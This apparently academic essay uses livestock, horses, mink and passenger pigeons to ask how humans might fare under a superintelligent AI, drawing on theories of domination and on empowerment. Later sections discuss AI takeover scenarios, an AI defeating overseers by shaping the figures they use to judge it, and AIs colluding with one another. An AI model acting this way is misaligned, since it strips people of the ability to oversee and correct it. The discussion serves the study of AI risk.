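The rows are ordered from most to least numerous. Cattle are the least numerous but have the greatest total weight, with humans a close second. Chickens outnumber cattle by about 18 to 1, but the cattle together weigh 14 times as much.

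Mixing the two units produces errors that are easy to miss. Ants outweigh poultry by more than two to one when both are measured in the same unit, but comparing 12 million tons of ants in one unit with 30 million tons of poultry in the other makes poultry seem heavier.

The estimate for ants is by far the least certain in the table. Earlier estimates ran from 5 to 100 million tons of carbon, as Fayle and Klimes recount, and most of them took a 1960 guess at the world's total number of insects and assumed that a fixed share were ants. The first published figure appeared in a children's book. Schultheiss and colleagues collected counts of ants in leaf litter from around the world and scaled them up by habitat. Fayle and Klimes expect the total to rise, because ants in the soil and the treetops are hard to count. At one site in Borneo, researchers who sampled every layer of the canopy found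 806 ants per square meter, while sampling from the ground found 40. But the estimate may also be too high in one respect, because ant specialists probably prefer to work in undisturbed places, where ants are more common. Rosenberg and colleagues arrive at a similar figure. They put the dry mass of soil arthropods at about 200 million tons. Taking a tenth of that as ants, and halving it to convert to carbon, gives 10 million tons.

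The row for ants covers thousands of species, so a fairer wild comparison for cattle is Antarctic krill, a single species of small crustacean. Its population, which grew without human help, contains about 50 million tons of carbon, close to the figures for humans and cattle, according to *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018).

### Livestock up, wild mammals down

Bar-On and colleagues drew on hundreds of studies to estimate the biomass of all living things. They report it in tons of carbon because an organism's carbon mass does not depend on how much water it holds. The total is about 550 billion tons. Plants make up 450 billion of this, all animals together about 2 billion, and humans 0.06 billion, or roughly one nine-thousandth of the total.

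Biomass is more useful for comparing animals that live on similar food and land than as a general test of prevailing. Under a general test, trees would come first, and much of their mass is wood. In the 2018 census, livestock amount to about 100 million tons of carbon and wild mammals to 7 million. Poultry, at 5 million, outweigh all wild birds, at 2 million.

The bird comparison is much less certain than the mammal one. Bar-On and colleagues estimated the weight of wild birds in two ways, and Our World in Data converts the results to live weights of 24 million and 5 million tons. They used the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which is about 11 million tons. If the higher estimate is right, poultry would outweigh wild birds only slightly.

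Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, from the same research group, later revised the mammal figures in *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023). They estimate live weights of about 630 million tons for livestock, 390 million for humans and 40 million for wild marine mammals. Wild land mammals weigh only about 20 million tons, roughly as much as the world's dogs.

The Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) summarizes the group's latest paper, which found that since 1850 wild mammals have fallen from about 200 million tons to 60 million, while humans and domesticated animals have grown to about 1.1 billion tons. Wild mammals made up about half of all mammal biomass in 1850, and Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) reports that they now make up about 5%.

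Survival alone does not show how far a species has declined. Wild marine mammals have lost around 70% of their biomass since 1850, mostly to whaling, yet only about 2% of their species are recorded as extinct. Dirzo, Ceballos and Ehrlich (2022), in *Circling the drain*, note that fewer than 700 vertebrate species have been recorded as extinct or extinct in the wild in the last 520 years. They argue that this modest figure is misleading because the real damage is the loss of local populations of species that still exist elsewhere.

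Estimates for wild mammals remain rough. Counts of whole populations exist for only about 6% of land species, though these include most of the heavy ones, and the rest are estimated with a statistical model. For land species with no historical records, Greenspoon's group assumed that their biomass had not changed since 1850. If those species have declined too, the true decline is steeper than the published estimate.

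Other biologists think the present-day figure is too low. Luca Santini and colleagues estimated from local population densities that just 158 species together weigh 55 million tons. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) respond in *Reply to Santini et al.* that about 85% of that weight comes from ten species, and that the method gives population sizes far above what specialists accept. The objection to the method is persuasive, since animals are not as common everywhere as in the places where people choose to study them. But the dispute hardly matters here, because even 55 million tons would be less than a tenth of the weight of livestock.

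Estimates also vary for livestock, even though farmers own, count and sell these animals. Dirzo and colleagues cite 1,850 million tons for all vertebrates in 2015, 76% of it domesticated. That makes about 1,400 million tons of domesticated animals, more than twice the Weizmann group's figure.

A more consequential disagreement is about the mass of mammals before humans spread across the world. Bar-On and colleagues calculated that total mammal mass has grown about fourfold, from 40 to 170 million tons of carbon, as people and livestock came to dominate, but they warned that prehuman values are very hard to estimate. Their prehuman figure for land mammals relied on a 2008 paper by the paleontologist Anthony Barnosky. In *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023) say they think Barnosky's estimate was much too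 low.

They estimate that grazing and fire could have kept 62 million square kilometers of the Earth's land open, and that this land carried at least 10 tons of wild herbivores per square kilometer, as is found on well-studied grazing lands, for a total of 620 million tons. Another 71 million square kilometers of drier land and rain forest, at 1 ton per square kilometer, add about 70 million. The total is close to 700 million tons of live weight, compared with the 200 million they attribute to Barnosky. Other researchers, working from methane trapped in ancient ice, estimated about 800 million.

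The figure of 10 tons is the weak point because it comes largely from places famous for their herds. Applying it to 62 million square kilometers may repeat the mistake that Greenspoon's group found in Santini's method. But the methane evidence does not depend on that figure, so Barnosky's number is probably too low.

If Manzano and colleagues are right, people have increased the total mass of mammals much less than the fourfold figure suggests, and have mostly replaced wild herbivores with livestock. The decline in wild land mammals is also steeper. Today's 20 million tons is 83% below Our World in Data's version of the old baseline, about 120 million tons, but 97% below a baseline of 700 million. Livestock are equally numerous in both cases, but if the higher baseline is right, more of their success is due to the removal of wild mammals.

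### The claim that domesticated animals have prevailed

In a 2015 essay on industrial farming, the historian Yuval Noah Harari observed that chickens, cows and pigs are the most successful animals ever if success is measured by numbers. By his account, the chicken was a rare bird living in a few parts of South Asia ten thousand years ago. Chickens now live on every continent except Antarctica.

Taken literally, Harari's claim is true of chickens but not of cows or pigs. No other bird comes near the chicken's 27 billion, but there are about five people for every cow and eight for every pig. Cattle do rank first among mammals by total weight, so "numbers" in Harari's sentence has to cover both population and total weight, which rank the animals differently. He must also mean large animals, because ants outnumber chickens by more than 700,000 to one.

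Harari himself does not accept this standard. He objects that the success of domesticated species came with individual suffering on a scale that he thinks was unprecedented. This objection concerns welfare, so someone could accept all of it and still maintain that chickens have prevailed. But it does make chickens a poor source of reassurance about AI, because people who hope that humanity will flourish under AI are not hoping for a large population of caged humans.

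A headcount also doesn't show how long the animals live. Farmers slaughter about 74 billion chickens a year, according to FAO data. If 27.6 billion are alive at any moment and 74 billion leave the population each year, the average chicken lives for 27.6 ÷ 74 of a year, or about four and a half months. Birds raised for meat die younger than that, because laying hens live longer and raise the average. If chickens lived eight years each, the population could stay the same size with fewer than four billion deaths a year.

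Biomass has a similar limitation, because the keeper of a domesticated species controls both the number of animals and the weight of each. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed in 2014 how much heavier breeders have made chickens. They raised three strains on the same feed, and at eight weeks a strain from 2005 weighed more than four times as much as one that breeders had not selected for growth since 1957. The extra weight raises the biomass of chickens, but farmers wanted it for the meat.

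Stephen Budiansky, an American science writer, has made the most serious case that the arrangement was good for the animals. In *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992) he argues that domestication was more than people capturing and enslaving wild species. As the last ice age ended, some animals did better by staying near human camps, where they found scraps and some protection from predators. Less fearful, more adaptable individuals, which kept some of the curiosity of young animals into adulthood, did best. Natural selection therefore favored tameness before anyone set out to breed for it. In Budiansky's view the animals "chose" domestication in the only way a species can choose anything, by leaving more descendants when they took it up. They gave up independence, and often their lives, but their lines multiplied while many of their wild relatives dwindled. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle,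 died out in Poland in 1627.

Good evidence supports part of this story. Dogs and cats very likely began as hangers-on. Chickens may have too. Their oldest securely dated bones are from Thailand about 3,500 years ago, when people there had started to grow grain that would have attracted wild junglefowl. But the archaeologist Melinda Zeder distinguishes this route from two others. Hunters seem to have brought sheep, goats and cattle under control by managing herds they already hunted, and people deliberately captured horses and donkeys for their strength. Budiansky's account therefore fits cats far better than cattle, which make up most of the biomass.

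A further problem with the comparison to a bargain is that a party to a bargain can usually refuse new terms or leave. For most of the last ten thousand years, a cow got grazing, some shelter and several years of life. In the twentieth century, farmers moved many animals indoors, shortened their lives and bred them for faster growth, and the animals could not hold them to the earlier terms. Most commercial turkeys now have such heavy breasts that they cannot mate without human help, so they could not sustain a wild population if released. Budiansky can answer that turkeys still benefit by the measure he uses, since there are far more of them than before people began to keep them. That is correct, but his whole case then depends on the numbers staying high.

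### Horses after the engine

Horses give the clearest test of whether they do. The US Department of Agriculture counted more than 26 million horses and mules on American farms in the late 1910s and about 3 million in 1960, when it stopped counting. The number fell by nearly 90% in just over 40 years, and these counts leave out the horses that had pulled wagons and streetcars in the cities.

Tractors and trucks replaced horses because they did the same work for less money, not because anyone had turned against horses. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark wrote that there was always some wage at which every horse in England could have stayed in work, but that wage had fallen so low that it would not pay for the horse's feed.

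Few people would have predicted this from the numbers. Britain had steam railways from the 1820s, and its horse population grew for the rest of the century because trains brought more goods and passengers to stations and horses had to carry them onward. According to Clark, England's working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. American numbers were still rising when Ford began to sell the Model T in 1908. A population can therefore grow for decades alongside the machines that will replace it, as long as the machines can't yet do some part of the job.

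It helps to write down the keeper's side of the decision. A keeper who cares only about gain will keep one more animal as long as

v > c + r

where v is the value of what the animal provides, c is what it costs to feed and look after, including any harm it causes, and r is what the keeper could earn from the same land, feed and labor in their best other use. The number of animals settles near the point where the two sides are equal for the last animal kept. Nothing in the condition refers to how many animals there were before, or how long their ancestors had served.

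For horses, v collapsed. The term r mattered too, because around the First World War roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules, and farmers could use that land to grow food for sale instead.

A domesticated animal's population can also shrink while people want as much as ever of what it provides. American farmers kept more than 25 million dairy cows in 1944. They now keep between nine and ten million, which together produce nearly twice as much milk. Better breeding and feeding made each cow far more productive, and since people will drink only so much milk, farmers needed fewer cows. The keeper values the milk, so a cow is worth keeping only while it remains the cheapest way to produce it.

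### Denmark's mink

In the mink case, the term that changed was c. In 2020 the coronavirus spread through mink farms in Denmark, then one of the world's largest producers of mink fur, and passed from the animals back to people. In at least one case it was a variant that health officials feared might make future vaccines less effective. On November 4 the government ordered the killing of every farmed mink in the country, between 15 and 17 million animals, and most were dead within weeks.

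It soon emerged that the government had no legal authority to order the killing of healthy herds outside the infected areas. The agriculture minister resigned, and an official commission later criticized several senior civil servants. But the law at issue protected the farmers' property, and they received compensation. Parliament then banned mink farming until the end of 2022, and few farmers returned to it.

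This cull does not appear in the livestock statistics because FAO's count leaves out animals kept for their fur, as Our World in Data notes. It also did not endanger the species. American mink still live wild in North America, and the descendants of escaped ones live in the Danish countryside, where hunters try to get rid of them. The farmed mink vanished even though they had food, shelter and owners with a financial interest in keeping them alive, none of which the wild mink had.

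Poultry farmers in the United States have lost or killed well over 150 million birds because of avian flu since 2022, about ten times the number of mink in the Danish case. The two cases differ only in what the keepers wanted afterwards. The poultry farmers restocked because people still wanted eggs.

### The passenger pigeon

A species can die out even when people have a use for it. Passenger pigeons were probably the most numerous birds in North America when Europeans arrived, numbering perhaps three to five billion. Americans liked to eat them, as they like to eat chicken, and by the 1870s hunters could learn of a nesting colony by telegraph and ship the birds to the cities by rail. People last saw wild birds around 1900, and the last captive one, Martha, died at the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

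Demand for chicken meat has produced billions of chickens because farmers own their hens and keep some back to breed for the next year. Demand for meat also helped drive the passenger pigeon, which once numbered in the billions, to extinction. Nobody owned the pigeons, so a hunter who spared a nesting colony only left it for the next hunter. Industrial whaling depleted whales in the same way, and they have only partly recovered since the international moratorium of 1986.

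The passenger pigeon's numbers did not protect it either, and may even have been a weakness. The birds bred in enormous colonies, which let them overwhelm hawks and other predators, and biologists suspect that they bred badly once only small groups were left. If so, a population of many thousands was already too small to recover, whereas rats can rebuild a colony from a few survivors.

So being useful to a keeper can raise a species' numbers only if someone controls the breeding and expects to benefit later. This complicates the hope that AI systems would keep people around because they were useful. A single system with long-range plans might act like the farmer, but rival systems that each wanted labor or land from people, and didn't expect to be in charge next year, would act more like the pigeon hunters.

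### Whether people would go the way of the horse

People who doubt that AI would wipe out humanity sometimes point out that horses are still here. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone. They respond to the horse argument in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

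Horses lost more than 80% of their peak population. An 80% loss among humans today would mean about 6.5 billion fewer people, and it would be the worst thing that has ever happened. This is a fair answer to anyone who cites horses as a reassuring example. It also shows why survival is the wrong measure for the comparison, since it doesn't capture the decline of a species that survived.

The supplement describes the fall in horses as a massive upsurge in death, and many horses were slaughtered, some to supply a new pet food industry. But horses rarely live beyond 30, and the decline took over 40 years, so breeding fewer foals would have been enough to cause it. Similarly, if each human generation were half the size of the one before, the population would fall by 80% in under three generations without anybody being killed. Most people would think that far less terrible than a massacre, even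 if they thought it bad, but population size doesn't distinguish between the two.

Yudkowsky and Soares go on to argue that horses could have fared worse. Some survived because they were still useful on farms or gave rich people sport and novelty, and others because their owners loved them. Even fewer would be left if someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate. Humans would likewise survive under a superintelligent AI only if they were useful to it or it cared about them.

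They rule out usefulness as a reason for an AI to keep people, arguing that however much work a person could do, a sufficiently advanced AI could get more by putting the same matter and energy to another use. In terms of the keeper's condition, this is an argument about r. It matters because economists often reply that trade pays even when one side is better at everything. That is true when both sides are going to exist anyway, but it doesn't show that the stronger side gains by leaving the weaker one its land and food, and with horses it did not.

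This step in the argument depends on how advanced the AI is. Horses stayed useful through most of a century of steam power. Richards and colleagues argued in an essay on extinction that AI would need people to run mines and power plants, and they may be right about the early decades. If so, usefulness could protect people for a while, but the history of the horse suggests that population growth during that period would be poor evidence that the protection would last.

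Some economists object that people are not much like horses. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee pointed out in *Foreign Affairs* in 2015 that humans, unlike horses, can own capital and vote, so they can live on the proceeds of machines that have taken their jobs. This is a good answer to the fear that AI will make human labor worthless while people remain in charge, but a poor one to Yudkowsky and Soares, because property and voting rights protect people only as long as somebody enforces them, and a more capable agent in their sense could take what it wanted.

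Yudkowsky and Soares accept that many horses remain because people feel affection for them, but they think a hastily built AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. The evidence from horses can't settle whether an AI would care, but it does show how large a population affection can support where it exists. The American Horse Council, a trade association, estimated the number of horses in the United States at 9.2 million in 2005 and about 6.6 million in 2023. Its methods differ from those of the old farm counts, but both figures are more than twice the 3 million of 1960. Most of these horses do no work that a machine couldn't do better, and their owners pay a good deal to keep them.

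This kind of affection is selective, however. The Suffolk Punch, a heavy breed that plowed the fields of eastern England for centuries, was of little use to people who wanted to ride at weekends. Breeders registered only nine foals in 1966, and the breed is still rare. The horses whose numbers recovered were mostly lighter animals that suited their owners' new tastes.

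## Autonomy: living by one's own choices and being free of another's power

A riding horse in a good home has plenty to eat, light work and a long life, but its owner decides where it lives, when it runs and whether it breeds. Population size and biomass don't reflect that control, but autonomy does. The same horse can have one kind of autonomy, self-direction (living by its own choices), without the other, non-domination (being free of another's power).

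*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which a rider lets the reins go slack and the horse wanders wherever it likes. The horse has self-direction while nobody is steering it. But it lacks non-domination because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment, so Pettit denies that it is free.

### Freedom as having no master

Pettit calls his theory republican because it goes back to the Roman republic, where a free person was someone without a master. In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, he describes a slave whose master is kind, lets the slave do almost anything, and is so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The Romans did not count this slave as free, because the slave still had a master.

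Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, works up to domination from a single choice. Suppose a person, A, can choose X, Y or Z. Another agent, B, interferes by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misleading A about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these things. The two senses of autonomy can then be put side by side:

- A has self-direction in a choice if no B is interfering with it.
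- A has non-domination in a choice if no B could interfere with it at will.

Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets him speak freely at election time. The worker says whatever he likes, but only because the employer permits it.

Almost everyone is in somebody's power over some small matter, so Pettit limits the serious complaint to the basic liberties. These are the choices that people in a given society need in order to live well, such as whom to associate with, where to live and how to run their own affairs. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Passing this "eyeball test" does not require perfect safety, because social norms or the prospect of ostracism may restrain a powerful person as well as a law would. People can be dominated without knowing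 it, but whoever dominates them must be aware of having that power.

Interference can also occur without domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) repeats Pettit's example of an alcoholic who is grateful to a friend for locking the drinks cupboard. Hamilton says this is not domination because the lock improves the alcoholic's situation. That reason seems insufficient, because Pettit treats interference for what the interferer sees as someone's own good as a clear case of domination. The example works better if the alcoholic asked for the lock and can end the arrangement.

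### A cage, a home and a reserve

Pettit's subject is people, but both tests carry over to animals, which also make choices that someone else can block.

| | Does anyone direct its life now? | Could anyone do so at will? |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard in a cage | Yes, almost entirely | Yes |
| Well-kept dog | Partly | Yes |
| Leopard in a reserve | Hardly at all | Yes |
| Rat in a city | People keep trying | Not reliably |

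A dog with a kind owner may spend most of the day as it pleases, but the owner chooses its meals, its walks and usually whether it has puppies. The leopard in the reserve hunts, mates and sleeps where it likes, so it has much more self-direction than the dog, and the caged leopard has the least. The three differ little in non-domination, because the reserve's managers could cage the free leopard too. City rats are in the opposite position to the reserve leopard, since people set traps for them everywhere but no one can control what a city's rats do.

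Humans would lose non-domination under a more capable AI, because an agent that can usually get its way can more or less interfere at will. We hardly need the history of animals to see this, but that history can show how much self-direction a stronger species leaves to a weaker one. The amount varies enormously, depending on what people want from the animal.

### Citizens, denizens and sovereigns

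In *Zoopolis* (2011), the philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka consider how a stronger species might respect the autonomy of weaker ones. They sort animals into groups by how the animals live in relation to people. *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (Donaldson and Kymlicka 2013) restates the scheme and answers two critics, Alasdair Cochrane and Oscar Horta. Under the scheme, every animal would have a right not to be harmed or killed for human benefit, and further rights would depend on its group.

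Donaldson and Kymlicka propose that domesticated animals be citizens of a society shared with humans, with a share in public health care, for instance. The animals' autonomy is "dependent agency", which means acting on their own preferences with human help. Donaldson and Kymlicka favor sanctuaries where these animals can find out how closely they want to live with humans, choose their companions and learn to rely on people less.

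Liminal animals, such as crows and raccoons, live among people uninvited. They would be denizens, meaning residents who have a secure right to stay but take no part in the society's schemes of cooperation. Autonomy for a raccoon means running its own life in the city without people driving it out, though people would not owe it the care they owe a dog.

Donaldson and Kymlicka would give wild animals sovereignty over their territory, to protect them from conquest, displacement and alien rule. People would have to stop building roads and settlements there or taking its resources. Sovereignty would belong to everything living in a habitat, since predators and prey depend on the same land even though they are in conflict. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that an interest in running one's own life is more plausible for social species that raise a few young than for species that produce thousands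 of offspring, most of which soon die.

Horta objects that wild animals starve and eat one another, and asks why people should protect dogs from this but not deer. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that people could end predation only by penning each species separately and controlling its food, movement and breeding, which would turn nature into a zoo. They allow brief rescues that leave the individual to run its own life afterwards, such as pulling a drunk back from a cliff. They also point out that nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make Hondurans safer. That comparison is much less persuasive for a fish that starves soon after hatching than for creatures with a way of life to lose.

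Wild animals would have far more self-direction under this scheme than they have now, but they would still lack non-domination. In *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, a response to a later book by the same pair, Bauböck explains that human states are equals in that they make international law together. Treaties to protect wild animals would still be made among human states and monitored by human institutions. Domesticated animals might share decisions with people in a sanctuary, but the sanctuary would depend on laws passed by legislatures in which the animals could play no part. Bauböck thinks that animals' welfare and autonomy can improve only if reformers win over democratic majorities. So even under a scheme this generous, the animals would keep their autonomy only as long as human voters wanted them to.

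### The lucky outcome

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Some people like the idea. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet".

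Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that the lucky outcome would be a disaster too. His target is the hope that superintelligence will be safe if its designers can make it care about human welfare. Luck sets out the argument in numbered steps, which can be condensed to four:

1. People should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them.
2. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them.
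3. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Power is exercised "arbitrarily" in this sense if the people under it have no control over how its holder uses it, even if the holder only does good with it. Sparrow's example is a benevolent dictator. A democratic government differs because it is "hostage to reason". It has to justify its actions to its citizens, who can remove it if it fails to convince them. A superintelligence might listen to people carefully and do as they asked, but they could not remove it.

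Sparrow borrows the claim that a superintelligence could defeat human attempts to limit its power from writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He does not try to prove it, and he admits that he struggles to form an opinion on whether such machines are likely. His argument works best against people who already expect them and think friendliness would be enough.

### A master with no wish to interfere

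The first step assumes that anyone who is dominated is less free, and some philosophers deny this. On what Moen calls the pure negative view, which he associates with Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, you are free to do something as long as nobody prevents you, so someone else's unused power does not make you less free. The two views seldom lead to very different verdicts in ordinary life, because most people with unchecked power use it sooner or later. They differ most over a reliably friendly AI, since on the pure negative view people would have lost no freedom.

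Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, takes a middle position, arguing that domination lowers the value of a person's freedom but not its amount. On this view, people under a friendly AI might have more freedom than they do today, but each part of it would be less valuable, and they would have to decide whether the exchange was good.

Sparrow also argues that people would behave like pets. Dogs and cats try to please their owners so that they will be fed, and people would have similar reason to pander to the AI. They would also find it hard to make plans while wondering how it would react. This is plausible if people are unsure whether the AI will stay friendly. If they had good reason to trust it, flattery would be pointless and their plans would be safe. Sparrow's argument would then rest only on the AI's ability to interfere if it wanted to.

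It is hard to tell how much of our unease about a Roman slave with a kind master comes from the master's power alone. Such a slave had every reason to worry that the master would die, run into debt or change his mind, and we can't easily imagine the slave without that worry.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will. Government by algorithm might even reduce domination, since it would leave less to the discretion and moods of officials. But Sparks and Jayaram accept that an algorithm could pass on the will of its makers, as when a bank uses one to decide who gets a loan. Hamilton's own examples are advertising and social media algorithms, and he blames the companies behind them, which users and governments can rarely hold to account. That seems right about today's software, but it offers little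 reassurance about the AI in the second species argument, which has aims of its own.

In a 2026 paper, Pettit replies to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the wrong lies in subordination, where one person ranks beneath another. On Kolodny's account, only natural persons in real relationships can subordinate one another, so an AI presumably could not subordinate humans. As Pettit reads him, a stronger person can also undo the subordination by refusing to use or endorse their power. Humans could therefore be under an AI's power without being its inferiors in Kolodny's sense. But Kolodny concedes that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, and a superintelligence would surely be such a power.

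### Whether limits could bind a superintelligence

The third step would fail if people could make the AI unable to act against them. Designers might try to do this by limiting what it can want. Sparrow accepts that freedom could survive if the AI were designed so that it could never want to harm human interests. He doubts that anyone could build such a machine and wonders whether it would still count as an agent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents.

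Luck is right about agency, but Sparrow has another worry that is harder to answer. A machine built with a fixed idea of human interests may keep acting on it after people have changed their minds. Its designers would in effect have permanently decided for everyone what counts as a human interest.

Another possibility is to limit the AI's authority without changing what it wants. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines a superintelligence with a narrow official role, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. A constitution confines it to that role, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate needs regular renewal. Rost also assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job.

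He compares this with human institutions that have power over people who know less than they do. Central bankers usually understand monetary policy better than legislators, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target and can change the bank's mandate. The European Commission has to take account of national governments, the European Parliament and the courts, though critics think there is too little political contest over what it does. Roman dictators were meant to hold full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus, the classic example, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. He could have tried to stay, but other Romans expected him to leave and could have made trouble for him if he hadn't.

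All of these arrangements depend on overseers who can tell whether the holder of power is behaving well and act if not. Rost argues that with a large enough gap in ability, a right to override the AI would have no practical force, because the overseers could not follow its reasons and it could shape the figures they used to judge its results. Checks that fail separately in human institutions would fail together. The AI's role would also tend to grow lawfully, because legislatures would give it more tasks after seeing how well it did the first ones.

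Rost considers the charge that he fixed this result in advance by taking his standards from democratic theory. He answers that the same standards give mixed results for human institutions, so they do not condemn everything. His definition of the gap is a more serious difficulty. He calls the gap "radical" when the overseers can no longer judge the AI well enough for the usual checks to work, so those checks fail by definition. It remains open whether any real AI would create such a gap, and in which fields. A system could be far better than people at designing drugs and still be unable to stop them from switching it off.

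Rost suggests that several AIs might check one another. This could work, but people would then depend on the AIs not making a deal among themselves. He also thinks an AI might reason its way to accepting correction because it saw that keeping people's trust was useful. Pettit's standard leaves room for this, since it allows norms as well as laws to restrain the powerful. But ostracism works on a rich neighbor because he wants company and customers, and it isn't clear what a superintelligence would want from people that they could withhold.

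### The case for accepting dependence

People already depend on institutions much stronger than themselves, such as hospitals they cannot supervise and governments they cannot overthrow alone, and mostly accept it. Sparrow can reply that citizens acting together can overthrow a government, whereas all of humanity acting together could not overthrow a superintelligence. This difference means little to people whose government already ignores them. A friendly AI that let them live as they liked would give them far more self-direction and take away little non-domination, because they have so little now. But an AI might hold power indefinitely, whereas dictators die and regimes fall.

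Protection can also be worth more than independence. A stray dog has no owner, but it usually lives a shorter, hungrier life than a pet, and few people would turn a pet out to make it independent. An AI might offer humans much more than an owner offers a pet, including cures for most diseases and more choice in how to live than almost anyone has now.

Luck accepts that domination reduces freedom, but he doubts that people should want to be free of all domination. He argues that if Sparrow is right, people should also hope that God does not exist, since God could interfere at will and nobody could remove him. Luck also imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people try to destroy alien civilizations that might threaten their comfort. An AI that could act against human interests would stop them. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom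 as they can have while still allowing for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so.

Luck's examples show that other goods can outweigh non-domination. Sparrow largely agrees, since he grants that people might in some circumstances be right to become an AI's pets, so long as they see the prospect as a threat. But both examples involve a dominator known to be good. Believers take God to be perfectly good by nature, whereas fallible people would have built the AI. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly AI would qualify.

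His comparison with parents, which he takes from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, has a different weakness. Parents need power over their children because children raised without it would lose much of the care and intimacy they need, but that reason lapses when the children grow up. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept paternalism only if it is temporary and leaves the individual able to become autonomous, and an AI's permanent care of adults would not meet that condition.

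Donaldson and Kymlicka's view of dependence also helps explain why a dog's good life is a poor model for humans. They object to treating individuals as dependent in matters they can manage themselves, and to making them dependent in the first place, as breeders did with domesticated animals. They don't think dependence itself is demeaning, since everyone is dependent at some time. People have bred dogs over thousands of years to enjoy human company, so a kind home suits them. A leopard would be miserable in the same home. The first humans in an AI's care would be more like the leopard, because they would be used to running their own lives. Their descendants might come to like being cared for, as dogs do, especially if the AI chose which of them had children.

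## Control over the future, and the argument from endangered apes

People can give an animal a good home and let it do much as it likes, and still decide whether its species survives in the long run. Control over the future is therefore separate from autonomy, which concerns how the animals live now.

A species has at least some influence over the long-run outcome if different choices by its members would change it. If the outcome would be the same whatever they did, they have no control over it, however freely they live in the meantime.

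Influence alone does not amount to control. Ants in the Amazon shape their forest, and gorillas shape theirs by spreading the seeds of the fruit they eat, but neither knows what effects its choices will have.

A species also chooses only through its members, who may be unable to act together. If everyone stopped burning coal tomorrow, the climate of the next century would be different, but no single person can bring that about. The test is fair only if it is limited to choices that members could make, given what they know and how well they can coordinate.

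### A species' own fate and the world's future

Tuvalu, a Pacific island country of about 10,000 people, elects its own government and decides how to run its schools and fisheries, but it has almost no effect on how much carbon dioxide the rest of the world emits. Its people therefore have some control over their own fate and next to none over the world's future. Their lack of control over the world's future can also weaken their control over their own fate, because Tuvalu's islands rise only a few meters above the sea and other countries' emissions will help determine how long people can live there.

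Humans under a more capable AI could be in a similar position. The AI might leave people in full control of one territory while it decided what to do with the rest of the Earth and the other planets. Someone who cares mainly about people's present way of life might accept this, but someone who cares about what humanity could achieve over millions of years would consider it an enormous loss.

### Empowerment

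AI researchers have tried to put a number on control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, a 2005 conference paper, asked what sugar does for a bacterium, high rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Their answer was that each gives its owner more options. They treat an agent's actions as a message and what the agent later senses as the message received. Empowerment is the most information that the agent could send to its own senses by acting:

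Eₙ = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ)

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent senses at time t + n. I is mutual information, the average number of bits of information that Sₜ₊ₙ gives about which actions the agent took. The maximum is over every probability distribution p(aⁿ) from which the agent could draw its actions. This is because empowerment measures what an agent could do, so a gorilla that sleeps in the same place every night out of habit has as much empowerment as one that moves around.

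Mutual information is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the actions. In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, nothing remains uncertain once one knows the actions. The first term is largest when every reachable outcome is equally likely. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the measure, show, the formula then reduces to

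Eₙ = log₂ N

where N is the number of different outcomes that the agent can reach and tell apart.

Suppose a gorilla can walk to any of four nesting sites. Over one step, N is 4, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Now suppose a keeper comes the next day and moves the gorilla to the first of the four sites, whichever one it chose. Over two steps, the gorilla can only end up at that site, so N is 1 and its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The gorilla still chooses where to spend the first night, but its choice doesn't affect where it ends up.

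There are also intermediate cases. If the keeper comes only half the time, at random, and each time takes the gorilla to a fifth place outside the forest, half of the gorilla's choices take effect and its two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

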